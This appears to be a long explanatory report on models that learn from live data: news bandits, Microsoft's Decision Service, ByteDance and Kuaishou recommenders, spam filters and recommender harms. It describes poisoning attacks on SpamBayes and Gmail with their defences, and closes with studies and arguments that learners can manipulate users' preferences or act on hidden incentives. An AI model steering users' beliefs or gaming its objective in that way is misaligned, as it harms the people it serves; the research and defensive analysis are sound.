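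The square root measures how uncertain that prediction is. The matrix $A_a$ summarises the visitors who have already seen the article. It starts as the identity matrix and grows by $x x^{\top}$ with each showing, so its inverse shrinks, most of all for the kinds of visitor who have seen the article often. Engineers choose $\alpha$, which sets how much the uncertainty counts. In theory, a value of about 2.4 gives a margin that holds 95% of the time, but Li and colleagues note that this can be too cautious in practice, and they tuned $\alpha$ on data instead.

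With only the constant feature, the predicted click rate is the number of clicks divided by $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of showings, and the uncertainty is $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, A has had 10,000 showings at 10%, and B has had 100 at 9%. A scores 10% plus 1%, or 11%. B scores 8.9% plus 10%, or 18.9%, so B goes on the page. If B's true click rate is 12%, it stays there. If its true rate is 9%, its score falls to 11% after about 2,500 showings, and from then on it appears only occasionally. The method explores without making any random choices, because uncertainty raises an article's score.

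After each view, the program updates $A_a$ and solves directly for the article's best weights, instead of taking a small step along a gradient. This is still an online weight update. Its theoretical guarantee is stronger in one respect than the regret bound for gradient descent, because regret in a bandit problem compares the program's choices with the best available article for each visitor, even one the program never showed. Li and colleagues say that, for a fixed set of articles, a version of the method keeps this regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, provided that click rates are a linear function of the features.

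### Testing a learner on old clicks

A bandit method is hard to test without running it on live users, because an old log lacks the outcomes of choices the old system didn't make. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using a log from May 2009, when Yahoo! showed randomly chosen articles to a random selection of its visitors.

Their evaluation program replays the log one event at a time. It gives the new method the visitor's features and the list of articles, and the method picks one. If the pick matches the article that Yahoo! actually showed, the program reveals whether the visitor clicked, and the method learns from the result. If not, the program discards the event. With 20 articles, the program keeps one event in 20 on average, so 36 million events would yield about 1.8 million. Because the original choices were random, the kept events have the same distribution as live traffic would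 have had, and the measured click rate is right on average.

The proof assumes that events are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. But bandits are used on news because users' interests change, and Li and colleagues leave changes over time to later work.

They tuned each method on one day of the log and compared the methods on a week of it. They also simulated a common setup in which a site experiments on a small "learning bucket" of its traffic and shows everyone else, in the "deployment bucket", whichever article currently looks best. In the deployment bucket, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy method that estimated one click rate per article, regardless of the reader.

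Both methods updated after every usable event, so the 12.5% gain measures the value of knowing something about the reader, not the value of learning online. The gain also did not depend much on LinUCB's formula, since a simpler method that ran a separate context-free bandit for each of the five groups of users gained 11.6%.

When the system used no information about the reader, choosing articles by uncertainty did no better than ε-greedy in the deployment bucket, but it did 18.3% better in the learning bucket. Both methods eventually found good articles, but choosing by uncertainty showed fewer bad ones to the readers it experimented on.

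### Microsoft's Decision Service

An algorithm like LinUCB is a few lines of code, and most of what can go wrong lies around it. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, a general system for contextual bandits that Microsoft Research built after several of its own one-off deployments had failed in ways that were hard to trace. It runs a loop of four steps:

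1. Explore. A program on the website's servers picks an article, sometimes at random.
2. Log. It immediately records the visitor's features $x$, the choice $a$ and the probability $p$ with which it made that choice. A second program adds the reward $r$, such as a click, after a fixed wait.
3. Learn. An online learner updates the model with each completed record.
4. Deploy. The learner stores new versions of the model, and the website's servers download them.

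The unusual item in the log is the probability. With it, engineers can estimate how any other policy (a rule for choosing articles) would have done, even one they have never run, by a calculation called inverse propensity scoring:

$$\text{ips}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\; r_t}{p_t}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ keeps only the views where policy $\pi$ would have made the choice recorded in the log. Dividing by $p_t$ corrects for how rarely the system made that choice. In the two-article example, the system shows A 95% of the time and B 5%. A log of 10,000 views has 500 views of B, with 60 clicks. Each click counts as $1/0.05 = 20$ clicks, for a total of 1,200, so always showing B has an estimated click rate of 1,200 in 10,000, or 12%.

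The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for always showing A. It also requires some exploration, because a choice with zero probability is never recorded. But the same log can be used to evaluate many policies. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that evaluating a billion policies takes about as much data as 21 ordinary A/B tests, in which a company runs two versions side by side on separate groups of users.

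The other steps prevent specific failures. Sensational headlines get fast clicks, so a system that learned from each click as it arrived would favour them over articles that people open later. The logging program therefore holds every record for the same length of time, which is ten minutes at Microsoft's news site MSN. MSN's editors also sometimes lock a breaking story in place, and the calculation above goes wrong if the log records their story with the probability of the model's own choice. To see how much such errors matter, the researchers damaged a day of MSN data in five ways, trained a model on each damaged version, and compared its apparent click rate in training with its click rate on sound data. When the log was undamaged, the two rates always agreed to within 5%.

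| Fault in the log | How Agarwal and colleagues imitated it | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Some clicks arrive early | Moved the clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |
| Wrong probability | Overrode 10% of the recorded choices | 3.0 times |
| Choice leaks into the features | Added a feature marking the chosen article | 8.7 times |
| Altered feature | Reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 times |
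| Missing feature | Removed the users' demographic data | 2.4 times |

None of these faults would stop the website from working. As with a stalled click log, the model would keep learning from bad records while its own statistics looked normal.

On MSN's home page, the service competed with human editors, whose ordering had beaten earlier machine-learning attempts. In a two-week live test, it raised the click rate by more than 25% in one segment of the page and by 5.3% in another that had ten times the traffic. If the two segments had similar initial click rates, the combined gain was about 7%, well below the 25% to 30% in the paper's abstract. Visits per user and the length of visits held steady or rose. MSN made the service its default for logged-in users in early 2016. It set ε at 33%, so for a third of requests the program picked at random from the few dozen articles editors had selected,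 and it deployed a new model every five minutes.

MSN also supplies some of the best evidence that updating is worth the effort. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on one day's data, froze it, and tested it on the next two days. On the second day it got 73% as many clicks as a model trained on that day's data, and on the third day it got 46% as many. By that measure, a news site that retrained only once a day would lose about a quarter of its clicks. The gain in AUC in Monolith's advertising simulation was far smaller. Clicks and AUC aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes sense because most of the articles on a news page are new each morning.

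In another Microsoft project, acting on a model could prevent the collection of the data needed to check it. The company's cloud division had always waited ten minutes before restarting a machine that stopped responding, so researchers could tell from its logs what would have happened with any shorter wait. They estimated that better-chosen waits would cut the lost time by 19%. But once a program restarts a machine after two minutes, nobody can know whether the machine would have recovered in the third.

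Engineers can also audit the Decision Service, despite its speed. It records which version of the model made each decision, the seed of each random choice, and the order in which the learner processed events, so they can rerun a day of learning exactly. They used such reruns to trace a badly performing MSN model to a bug in the learning software, but had not yet tested them with several learners running in parallel.

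Microsoft later sold a similar loop as a cloud service called Personalizer. Microsoft's *Updates Archives* (2023) give 1 October 2026 as its retirement date, and Microsoft stopped customers from creating new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023. These notices were published in advance, so they don't confirm that Microsoft shut the service down on the planned date. Microsoft advised customers to move to an open-source version of the loop, which remains available to anyone.

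### Monolith and the price of freshness

Liu and colleagues' account of ByteDance's Monolith covers how to update a model of several terabytes every minute while it serves users, but doesn't discuss exploration. Nearly all of the model's size comes from embeddings. Each embedding is a list of weights for one user, video or other item. Engineers call these weights sparse parameters because each example involves only a few of them. The dense parameters are the weights of the neural network that every prediction uses.

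Many recommenders save memory by hashing, a calculation that assigns each ID a row in a table of fixed size. Sometimes two IDs get the same row. If a user who watches cooking videos shares a row with one who watches boxing, every update for the first also changes the second user's recommendations. These collisions become more common as new users and videos arrive, so they are a particular problem for a system that learns continuously.

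Monolith avoids collisions with cuckoo hashing. It keeps two tables and gives each ID one possible place in each. A new ID takes its place in the first table. If another ID is already there, that one moves to its own place in the second table, where it may displace a third. The moves continue until every ID has its own row, and if they form a loop, the program rebuilds the tables. Finding an ID later takes at most two look-ups. The researchers tested the benefit on 25 million film ratings, where ordinary hashing made about 8% of users and 3% of films collide. The version without collisions ranked films better from the first pass through the data and also did better in a live ByteDance model.

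To keep the served copy up to date, the training servers send it only the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer. If 100,000 IDs change in a minute and each has 1,024 weights, the transfer is about 400 megabytes, a tiny part of the whole model. The dense parameters are sent only once a day, so the model that answers users combines embeddings that are a minute old with a network that may be a day old. That combination never existed on the training servers, but Liu and colleagues report no noticeable loss from using it.

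They conclude that the interval between updates should be as short as possible, but their evidence doesn't fully support updating by the minute. In the simulation, going from hourly to half-hourly updates made almost no difference, and they tested nothing shorter. The live test compared online training with batch training and did not compare different intervals. The engineers chose to update by the minute because the trend favored shorter intervals and their computers could handle it.

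In return, the team accepted less protection against breakdowns. A server that fails loses whatever it has learned since its last snapshot. More frequent snapshots would preserve more of that learning, but copying terabytes takes a lot of computing resources, and the team found that one snapshot a day caused almost no loss of quality. By their calculation, if a model is spread over 1,000 servers and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users, that failure erases a day's learning about 15,000 of them.

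This reasoning covers the failure of a single machine, but not a bad stream of data that damages all 1,000 parts at once. If the daily snapshots were also the only restore points, undoing that damage could mean rolling every part back a whole day. The paper describes Monolith's use in BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product for other businesses, and never mentions TikTok, so it is weak evidence of how TikTok's own feed learns.

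### Generative recommenders at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese rival of TikTok, has published more about its recent systems. Its OneRec uses a generative model to produce video recommendations directly, replacing the usual chain of separate programs that find, filter and rank videos. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes live tests on the company's two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. On its own, the generative model raised the time people spent in the main app by 0.01%, well below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant. When a second model, called a reward model, scored the suggestions and selected among them, the gain was 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the Lite version. These results don't establish how often OneRec's weights change.

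Other Kuaishou systems do learn continuously. *KuaiFormer* (2024), which retrieves candidate videos, trains on live data and sends new weights to the serving system every few minutes or faster. The ranking model in *Ensure Timeliness and Accuracy* (2024) recommends live streams, whose content can change from moment to moment, and the system uses a 30-second trigger to assemble its training examples. *OneLoc* (2025), a generative model that recommends local businesses, trains on a stream of user logs, and the serving model is updated periodically.

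*TAGR* (August 2026) describes a live-stream advertising system whose generator learns partly from a reward model, which estimates how engaging and profitable each suggestion would be. Both models update from the same stream of user data, and the generator trains on the reward model's scores at intervals. The two models share some weights, and the engineers keep the scores stable by preventing the scoring step from changing those weights.

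People wrote the measure of error for Google's click model, and updates could not change it. People also write the formulas that train each model in TAGR, but the generator learns to raise the scores it gets from a reward model, whose weights also change with the data. If users' behaviour led the reward model to give bad recommendations high scores, the generator would learn to make those recommendations, even though nobody had changed its objective.

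### What is known about TikTok's US recommender

Under a 2024 law, ByteDance had to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban. Jacobs reports in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban* that ByteDance will lease its recommendation algorithm to a new joint venture, which will retrain it only on American users' data. Outlook Business' *TikTok Splits US Operations, Is ByteDance Losing Control?* reports the same terms, citing Bloomberg, and adds that the software company Oracle will audit compliance with the national security conditions. KTVU's *TikTok deal creates U.S.-based version, but questions remain about algorithm* quotes the company's promise to "retrain, test and update" the algorithm and notes that it didn't say what changes users might see.

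None of these accounts makes clear whether the venture starts from ByteDance's weights or from scratch, or whether "retrain" means a single exercise or continual learning. A single retraining would leave a frozen model that an auditor could take time to examine. With continual learning, Oracle would have to audit the training procedure and its data, because the weights could change within hours of an inspection.

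### What people still decide

People choose what counts as success. At MSN, it was a click on the article in the most prominent position, and engineers could test a different measure on stored data before adopting it. People also limit what the model can choose from. Yahoo!'s editors picked the articles and refreshed the pool every hour, and MSN's editors could override the model at any time. Experimenting on readers was less risky at both sites partly because an editor had already approved every article the program might show. A platform that takes millions of uploads can't hand-pick its pool, so showing a random item there is riskier.

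The amount of exploration is also a setting. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* explains how customers can set the percentage of requests used for exploration and how often the model trains. One option is to train every minute. Changing the exploration percentage discards the current model and trains a new one on the last two days of data.

Release tests cover less in these systems. MSN approved a learning method after a two-week trial, then deployed up to 288 new models a day that no person had tested individually. The Decision Service can compare each model's estimated click rate with that of a safe alternative in real time, and this comparison could be used to trigger an automatic rollback. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote, several of their customers planned alerts of this kind, but none had them in production. The researchers' next goal was to make the service "completely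 parameter free", which would presumably let the program set the exploration rate as well.

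## How do spam filters learn, and how do spammers exploit it?

Spam filters, like news recommenders, learn from what people do. Unlike a reader who skips a headline, spammers try to mislead the filter because they make money when it is wrong. They write much of the mail that a filter trains on, and they can open accounts and report messages like anyone else.

A spam filter can err by letting spam into the inbox or by sending good mail to the spam folder, where the recipient may never see it. Most users mind the second error far more. Attackers can try to cause either one. A spammer wants the filter to let junk through, while a dishonest competitor may want it to block a rival's mail.

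### From hand-written rules to word counts

Early filters looked for words that their developers associated with spam. *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), a trade-press article, reports that good mail sometimes contained the same words and that spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", each of which required a new rule.

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, argued that a filter should instead learn from mail the user had already sorted. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability that a message is junk from how often its features occur in known junk and known good mail. The method is "naive" because it assumes that features occur independently of one another within each class. The assumption is false for real language, but it makes the calculation easy.

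The filter used single words, about 35 phrases such as "only $", and about 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu. Because losing good mail is a serious error, the filter labelled a message junk only if the estimated probability that it was junk exceeded 99.9%.

On messages from saved mail folders, the filter using the full set of features caught 98.3% of the junk and misfiled no good mail. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained the filter on one user's 2,593 messages from the previous year, then ran it on everything that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of 177 good ones. One of the three was a junk email that someone had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam". The researchers argued for adaptive filters, but they didn't update the model during that week.

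The programmer Paul Graham popularized the method in his essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He says he spent about six months writing rules by hand before he tried statistics. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and misfiled 1.2% of his good mail, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch. He then had a program count the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. It found signs he hadn't thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which indicated spam as reliably as any pornographic term. He tested the filter only on his own mail, and reported that it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and lost no good mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he acknowledged that researchers had published the idea in 1998.

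### The score of a word

Graham's filter gives each word a score between 0 and 1. If a word occurs $b$ times in $n_b$ spam messages and $g$ times in $n_g$ good ones, its score, leaving aside some adjustments, is

$$p = \frac{b/n_b}{b/n_b + g/n_g}.$$

Suppose "meeting" occurs in 1 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 good ones. The word's score is 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01, which makes it strong evidence that a message is good. Then 100 more spam messages arrive, all containing the word, and the user reports every one. The word now occurs in 101 of 1,100 spam messages, or 9.2%, and its score rises to about 0.48, which is almost neutral, although the word is as common in good mail as before.

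To judge a whole message, the filter combines the scores of its words:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}.$$

This is the naive Bayes calculation for a mailbox where spam and good mail are equally common. It amounts to multiplying the words' odds, $p/(1-p)$. For example, an invitation from a professional association might contain "meeting", "unsubscribe" (with a score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1) and "offers" (0.96, or 24 to 1). Before the 100 spam messages, "meeting" has odds of 1 to 99. The combined odds are 19 × 24 / 99, or about 4.6 to 1, which is a spam probability of 82%. Graham's cut-off is 90%, so the invitation reaches the inbox. Afterwards, the odds for "meeting" are about 0.92 to 1 and the combined probability is 99.8%, so the invitation goes to the spam folder even though nobody has reported a message like it.

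Graham made several adjustments by trial and error. He doubled the counts from good mail to protect it. In this example, that would keep the later score of "meeting" to about 0.31, but the invitation would still go to the spam folder. He also kept every score between 0.01 and 0.99, gave a score of 0.4 to words the filter had never seen, and used only the 15 words in a message whose scores were furthest from 0.5.

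### Learning from the delete button

Graham proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Messages deleted as spam would go into the spam collection and everything else into the good one. Each click would change the counts and therefore the word scores, which act as the model's weights. This is online learning by counting, without gradients or a step size.

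He wanted each user to have their own scores. He often got mail about the programming language Lisp and had never had spam that mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. A spammer who didn't know his habits couldn't easily exploit this, and if a message got past his filter, his neighbour's might still catch it. Mail programs for ordinary users also began to include trainable filters. Mozilla added basic junk-mail classification to its mail program while developing version 1.3.

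A large webmail provider can also pool reports from all its users, so the first few people to report a new scam help protect everyone else, including people who never report spam. Pooling makes each report count for less. If the filter in the example had started with 100,000 messages of each kind and the same word rates, the 100 extra spam messages would have raised the score of "meeting" only from 0.01 to 0.02. An attacker therefore needs far more messages to shift a shared filter, but a successful attack affects far more people.

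### Why a fixed filter decays

When a spammer first writes "V1agra", Graham's filter has no record of the word and gives it a nearly neutral score of 0.4. Once users have reported about five copies, the score rises to 0.99 because the word has appeared only in spam. The disguised spelling is then at least as strong a sign of spam as the ordinary one. If the filter had stopped learning before the word appeared, the score would stay at 0.4.

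This is a form of concept drift in which an opponent chooses how the data changes. Spammers look for the changes that do the most damage, and if the filter never changes, they can search for as long as they like. They can open an account, send themselves different versions of a message until one reaches the inbox, and then send that version to millions of people.

*Attacks against machine learning*, by Google's Bursztein (2018), describes a more technical disguise. When the same attachment part appeared several times in a message, Gmail displayed only the last copy. A spammer exploited this by adding a first part full of reputable web domains, which the classifier would process but the user would not see. Engineers can fix this mismatch directly, whereas learning from reports is an indirect remedy.

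Graham compared earlier anti-spam methods to pesticides that breed resistant insects, and hoped that filters that changed along with spam would do better. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, the filter developer Zdziarski (2008) complained that machine learning had itself become a "cat and mouse game". He proposed making the filter learn how to split messages into words as well as how to score them.

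### What slow feedback costs

The best public tests of learning filters took place at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. Its spam track gave each filter messages in the order they had arrived. The filter classified each message and gave it a spam score, then received the correct classification from the test program, as it would from an ideal user. In the first year, 17 organisations entered 53 filters, which the organisers tested on 318,482 messages (Cormack, 2006, *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*).

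Real users don't report errors at once. They read their mail in batches, sometimes days later. The 2006 test therefore added a second version in which the right answer arrived late, after 500 to 1,000 further messages on average, depending on the collection. Cormack (2006), in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, reports how often each filter ranked a pair of messages wrongly, giving a random spam message a lower spam score than a random good one. These are the results for the filter that did best overall with immediate feedback:

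| Collection of mail | Wrong pairs per 10,000, immediate feedback | Wrong pairs per 10,000, delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Public, English | 5.4 | 16.7 |
| Public, Chinese | 0.35 | 6.7 |
| First private collection | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Second private collection | 13.0 | 36.9 |
| All four combined | 3.0 | 19.1 |

Delayed feedback multiplied this filter's combined errors by more than six, though from a very low starting point. Another filter's errors rose by a smaller factor, from 3.7 to 10.8 per 10,000 pairs, which was the best result of any filter with delayed feedback. Nearly every filter did worse with delay, and the exceptions were four entries from two groups, all on the first private collection.

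Part of the drop in performance from delayed feedback probably came from the start of each run, when the filter had to classify hundreds of messages before it had received many labels. The delay would matter less for a filter that had been in use for years. TREC measured how fast filters learn from honest labels, which is only part of what a live filter has to do. Its messages came from an archive, so spammers could not respond to a filter's decisions, and the simulated user never mislabeled a message, by mistake or on purpose.

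The 2007 test came closer to freezing the filters. It used all 75,419 messages delivered to one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes the test's delayed-feedback version as a model of users who may never report some errors. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) explains that filters in this version got feedback only on the first 10,000 messages. If mail arrived at a steady rate, they had about 12 days of training followed by 11 weeks without any.

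Some filters held up very well. In NIST's published results, the University of Waterloo's entries misfiled between 0.58% and 0.88% of good mail over the whole period and missed about 0.1% of spam. Weaker filters from another university missed between 3.45% and 8.78% of spam and misfiled up to 1.81% of good mail. These figures don't show how much continued feedback would have helped, and a filter could in principle have gone on training on its own guesses. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a filter becomes useless within days of its last update. Spam sent to everyone, without a particular filter in mind, may change fairly slowly. A filter large enough for spammers to study would presumably decay faster.

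Even simple filters were useful when they received regular feedback. In *Online supervised spam filter evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam (2007) ran variants of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person received over eight months. They found that such filters could remove 98% of spam while also removing 0.1% of legitimate mail.

### Poisoning a filter in the laboratory

Unlike disguising a message, data poisoning changes the filter's weights by giving it misleading examples to learn from. The 100 spam messages that mentioned "meeting" had this effect on a small scale, whether or not the sender intended it.

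In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested how far an attacker could take this against SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads that used a refined version of Graham's scores. SpamBayes sorts mail into good, spam and "unsure". The researchers imagined an organisation that trains one filter on everyone's mail and retrains it periodically, for example weekly. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that users would correctly label every attack email as spam.

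The filter was vulnerable even when its training emails were correctly labeled. In the first attack, the spam contained a huge number of ordinary words, and training on it raised those words' spam scores, so good mail began to look like spam. The researchers mixed attack messages into training sets of 10,000 emails drawn from the TREC 2005 collection. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the most effective practical word list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of good mail. Nelson and colleagues concluded that most users would gain nothing from keeping such a filter. Users might switch it off, which would let all the spam through.

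The attacker was more powerful than the 1% figure suggests, because the attack emails were enormous. Nelson and colleagues report that, at 2% of messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail. At 1%, it would have contained about three times as many. An administrator who checked message sizes might well have noticed the attack, although the researchers thought an attacker could get around such checks.

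The second attack targeted a single future email, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. In tests on 20 target messages, with 300 attack emails and a training set of 5,000, guessing 30% of a target's words was enough to change how SpamBayes classified 60% of the targets. This attack is harder to notice because the rest of the user's mail arrives normally, and the user may not have been expecting the missing message.

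The researchers also tested two defences. One screened each message before the filter learned from it, by training small filters with and without the message and comparing their errors on 50 test emails. Messages that did too much harm were left out of training. In a small experiment, this defence caught every attack email of the first kind without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, because the harm would appear only when the future email arrived, and the test set contained no copy of that email.

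The other defence left the poisoned scores in place and moved the cut-offs between good, unsure and spam. It kept good mail out of the spam folder, but almost all spam was marked unsure, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

One contributor to the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adopting the screening method. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he was already doing something similar intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

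The attacks didn't depend on online learning. Nelson and colleagues assumed periodic retraining, and said the attacks would work with any schedule as long as attack mail got into the training set. But as with a stalled click log, batch retraining leaves more time to catch the bad data than online learning does.

How easily a filter can be repaired also depends on which messages the operator has kept. In the "meeting" example, if the filter just kept learning from clean mail, it would need about 8,000 more spam messages without the word to bring the word's score back to 0.1, because old counts never fade. But if the operator had kept the 100 misleading messages and could identify them, subtracting them from the counts would restore the old score exactly.

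### False reports at Gmail

In the attacks Bursztein describes at Gmail, spammers instead reported large amounts of their own spam as "not spam", hoping the classifier would learn to let it through. He says some of the most advanced spammer groups did this regularly, and there were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

He doesn't say whether any of the attacks worked or how much spam reached inboxes as a result. Google would have good reasons not to disclose a successful attack, since doing so would embarrass the company and encourage others to try. His account does show that criminals considered the training process worth attacking and that Google detected at least some of the attacks.

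Bursztein recommends limiting how much any user or internet address can contribute to the training data. Suppose a scam uses a distinctive word that occurs in 1,000 of 10,000 spam messages and in no good ones. A spammer with 50 accounts uses each to falsely report 100 messages containing the word as good, which adds 5,000 messages to the good collection. Under Graham's basic formula, the word's score falls from 1 to 0.23. If the filter accepts only two reports per account, the spammer can add just 100 messages, and the score falls only to 0.91. The spammer can respond by getting more accounts. Bursztein notes that such limits, used across the industry, have helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

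His other safeguards are release checks much like those for ad-click models. Engineers compare a new classifier's decisions with the old one's on the same traffic, and test the new one on a fixed set of good and bad messages. At the time, Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so misleading one classifier wouldn't necessarily get a message through.

Evasion clearly works in practice, at least for a while. The evidence on poisoning is less complete. Nelson and colleagues damaged a real filter, but with simulated attacks. Bursztein saw real attacks but didn't report their effect, so neither documents a live filter that poisoning disabled.

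### When users disagree about what spam is

A spam report can be sincere and still be contentious, and campaign email is the best-known example. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (Iqbal et al., 2022) found that Gmail sent a larger share of Republican than of Democratic campaign email to spam, while Outlook and Yahoo did the reverse. Google replied that its filter responds to users' behaviour, not to politics. The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in August 2023, partly because US law protects companies that filter content. In August 2025, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, raised the issue in a letter to Google's parent company.

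Google's explanation is plausible, but it wouldn't settle whether the result was fair. Suppose two campaigns each send a million emails, and recipients report 0.1% of one campaign's messages and 0.3% of the other's. A filter that learns from reports will tend to treat the second campaign more harshly. But the same counts could arise because that campaign mailed people who had never signed up, because more of its recipients supported the other party, or because activists organised a reporting drive. Bursztein warns that people will use any feedback system to attack legitimate content, and so advises against linking reports directly to penalties.

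The difference can also reinforce itself. Nelson and colleagues note that the typical user rarely, if ever, looks in the spam folder. Once a campaign's mail goes there, few people will see it and mark it as good, even if many would have wanted it. The filter then gets little evidence of its mistake, as happens with an underrated ad.

Graham's separate filters would avoid some of this, since one person's reports wouldn't affect another person's mail. But a new user would have no protection until they had sorted some mail. The provider could supply a starting filter, but then somebody would have to decide what went into it.

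### What freezing would change

Freezing a filter's weights would stop poisoning for as long as they stayed frozen, because false reports and misleading words could no longer change them. But if engineers froze SpamBayes just after a successful attack, it would keep misclassifying 36% of good mail until they released a new version.

Freezing the filter would also make evasion more profitable, because a disguise that worked once would keep working until the next release. With monthly releases, a message that got through on the first day could keep getting through for a month, while a filter that learned from reports might block it after the first few complaints.

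A filter that no longer responded to users would protect political senders from organised reporting drives, but it also wouldn't change if thousands of people moved a campaign's mail back to their inboxes.

A provider could respond to new attacks without changing the classifier's weights. It could block a sender's address, limit how many messages an account can send, or update a list of known scam links. These measures work best when the spammer has to reuse something, such as a server or a web address. They are less useful against new wording from a new account, where a filter that learns from its users helps most.

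## Does live updating cause the harms blamed on recommenders?

Critics blame recommenders for spreading outrage, pushing people towards extreme politics and narrowing what they see. Many recommenders learn from live data, which makes breakdowns such as a stalled click log spread faster. But the critics usually mean harms from systems that work as intended, and these harms have three possible causes.

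The causes are the engineers' objective (such as clicks or watch time), the feedback loop between a model's recommendations and its training data, and the speed of updating. Freezing the model, or retraining it only once a month, would have different effects depending on the cause:

| Main cause | Under a frozen model | Under monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The harm continues | The harm continues |
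| Feedback loop | The harm stops growing | The harm keeps growing, perhaps more slowly |
| Speed of updating | The harm stops growing | The harm mostly disappears |

If people watch angry videos for longer than calm ones, a model trained once to maximise watch time will favour angry videos for as long as it stays in service, even without live updating.

### Russell's predictable user

The best-known argument that a recommender might change its users comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it from his book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to simply show people what they like, because a site can reliably find items that a predictable user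 will click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Computing's *Social media* reports that he said in his BBC Reith Lectures that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "in order to maximise its own reward".

Suppose a reader clicks on 10 of every 100 stories in a mixed feed. The reader would click on only 6 of the first 100 stories in a partisan feed, but those stories would turn the reader into a partisan who clicks on 20 of every 100 partisan stories from then on. Over a thousand stories, the partisan feed gets 186 clicks and the mixed feed gets 100. A program that researchers call myopic picks each story only by how likely the reader is to click on that story. It would never start the partisan feed, because the reader's chance of clicking is at first 6% for a partisan story and 10% for a story in the mixed feed.

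Russell's argument requires a training method that credits a recommendation with later clicks. The update rule in Google's click model doesn't do this, since each gradient is computed from one prediction and one outcome. Reinforcement learning can, because it adjusts a program's choices to raise its total reward over many steps. But engineers choose how many steps count when they set the objective, so they could count many for a model they train once a year and few for a model they update every minute.

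Russell also blames the objective. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he criticises the standard approach of building AI systems to optimise a fixed, known objective, because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. The Forum post calls his claim about recommenders "pretty bold and surprising" and includes a request for supporting evidence. Most of the direct evidence comes from simulations.

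### How a training method can expose an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied whether a program meant only to predict its users might change them. A program has an incentive to change its users if doing so would improve its score. The researchers call the incentive hidden if training never leads the program to act on it.

The first simulation used a program that guesses two random numbers, each of which averages zero. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected squared error in the current round. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes 1 from it in the next. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, because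 its gradient depends only on the current round's error.

The next version of the experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to guess high had an easier task in the next round, so they scored better and the program copied them. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the bad guess, even though nobody had changed the measure of error.

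In a second simulated test, each learner chose between "cooperate" and "defect", and its reward also depended on its previous choice. Defecting raised the immediate reward by half a point but lowered the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that considers only its immediate reward should therefore defect, and ordinary learners did. Those under population-based training often cooperated, which meant they were responding to later rewards that the engineers had set them to ignore.

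One result from this game is more worrying for ordinary online learners. An ε-greedy learner that explored on 10% of rounds, with no population and no credit for later rewards, still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so it tended to cooperate just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. It then credited the current choice with rewards that the previous one had produced. A news site's bandit could in principle make the same mistake, though a two-option game is weak evidence that any does.

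Finally, Krueger and colleagues simulated a small news site. Whenever an article appeared at the top, its readers became more interested in that topic. Readers who liked the top article became more likely to return, and the others became less likely to. Because the researchers built these changes into the simulation, the experiment could show only whether the training method increased them. With 20 learners and selection every ten steps, predictions improved sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Only learners with accuracy above 60% showed the extra change. The researchers tried rotating learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the two small tests but not on the news site.

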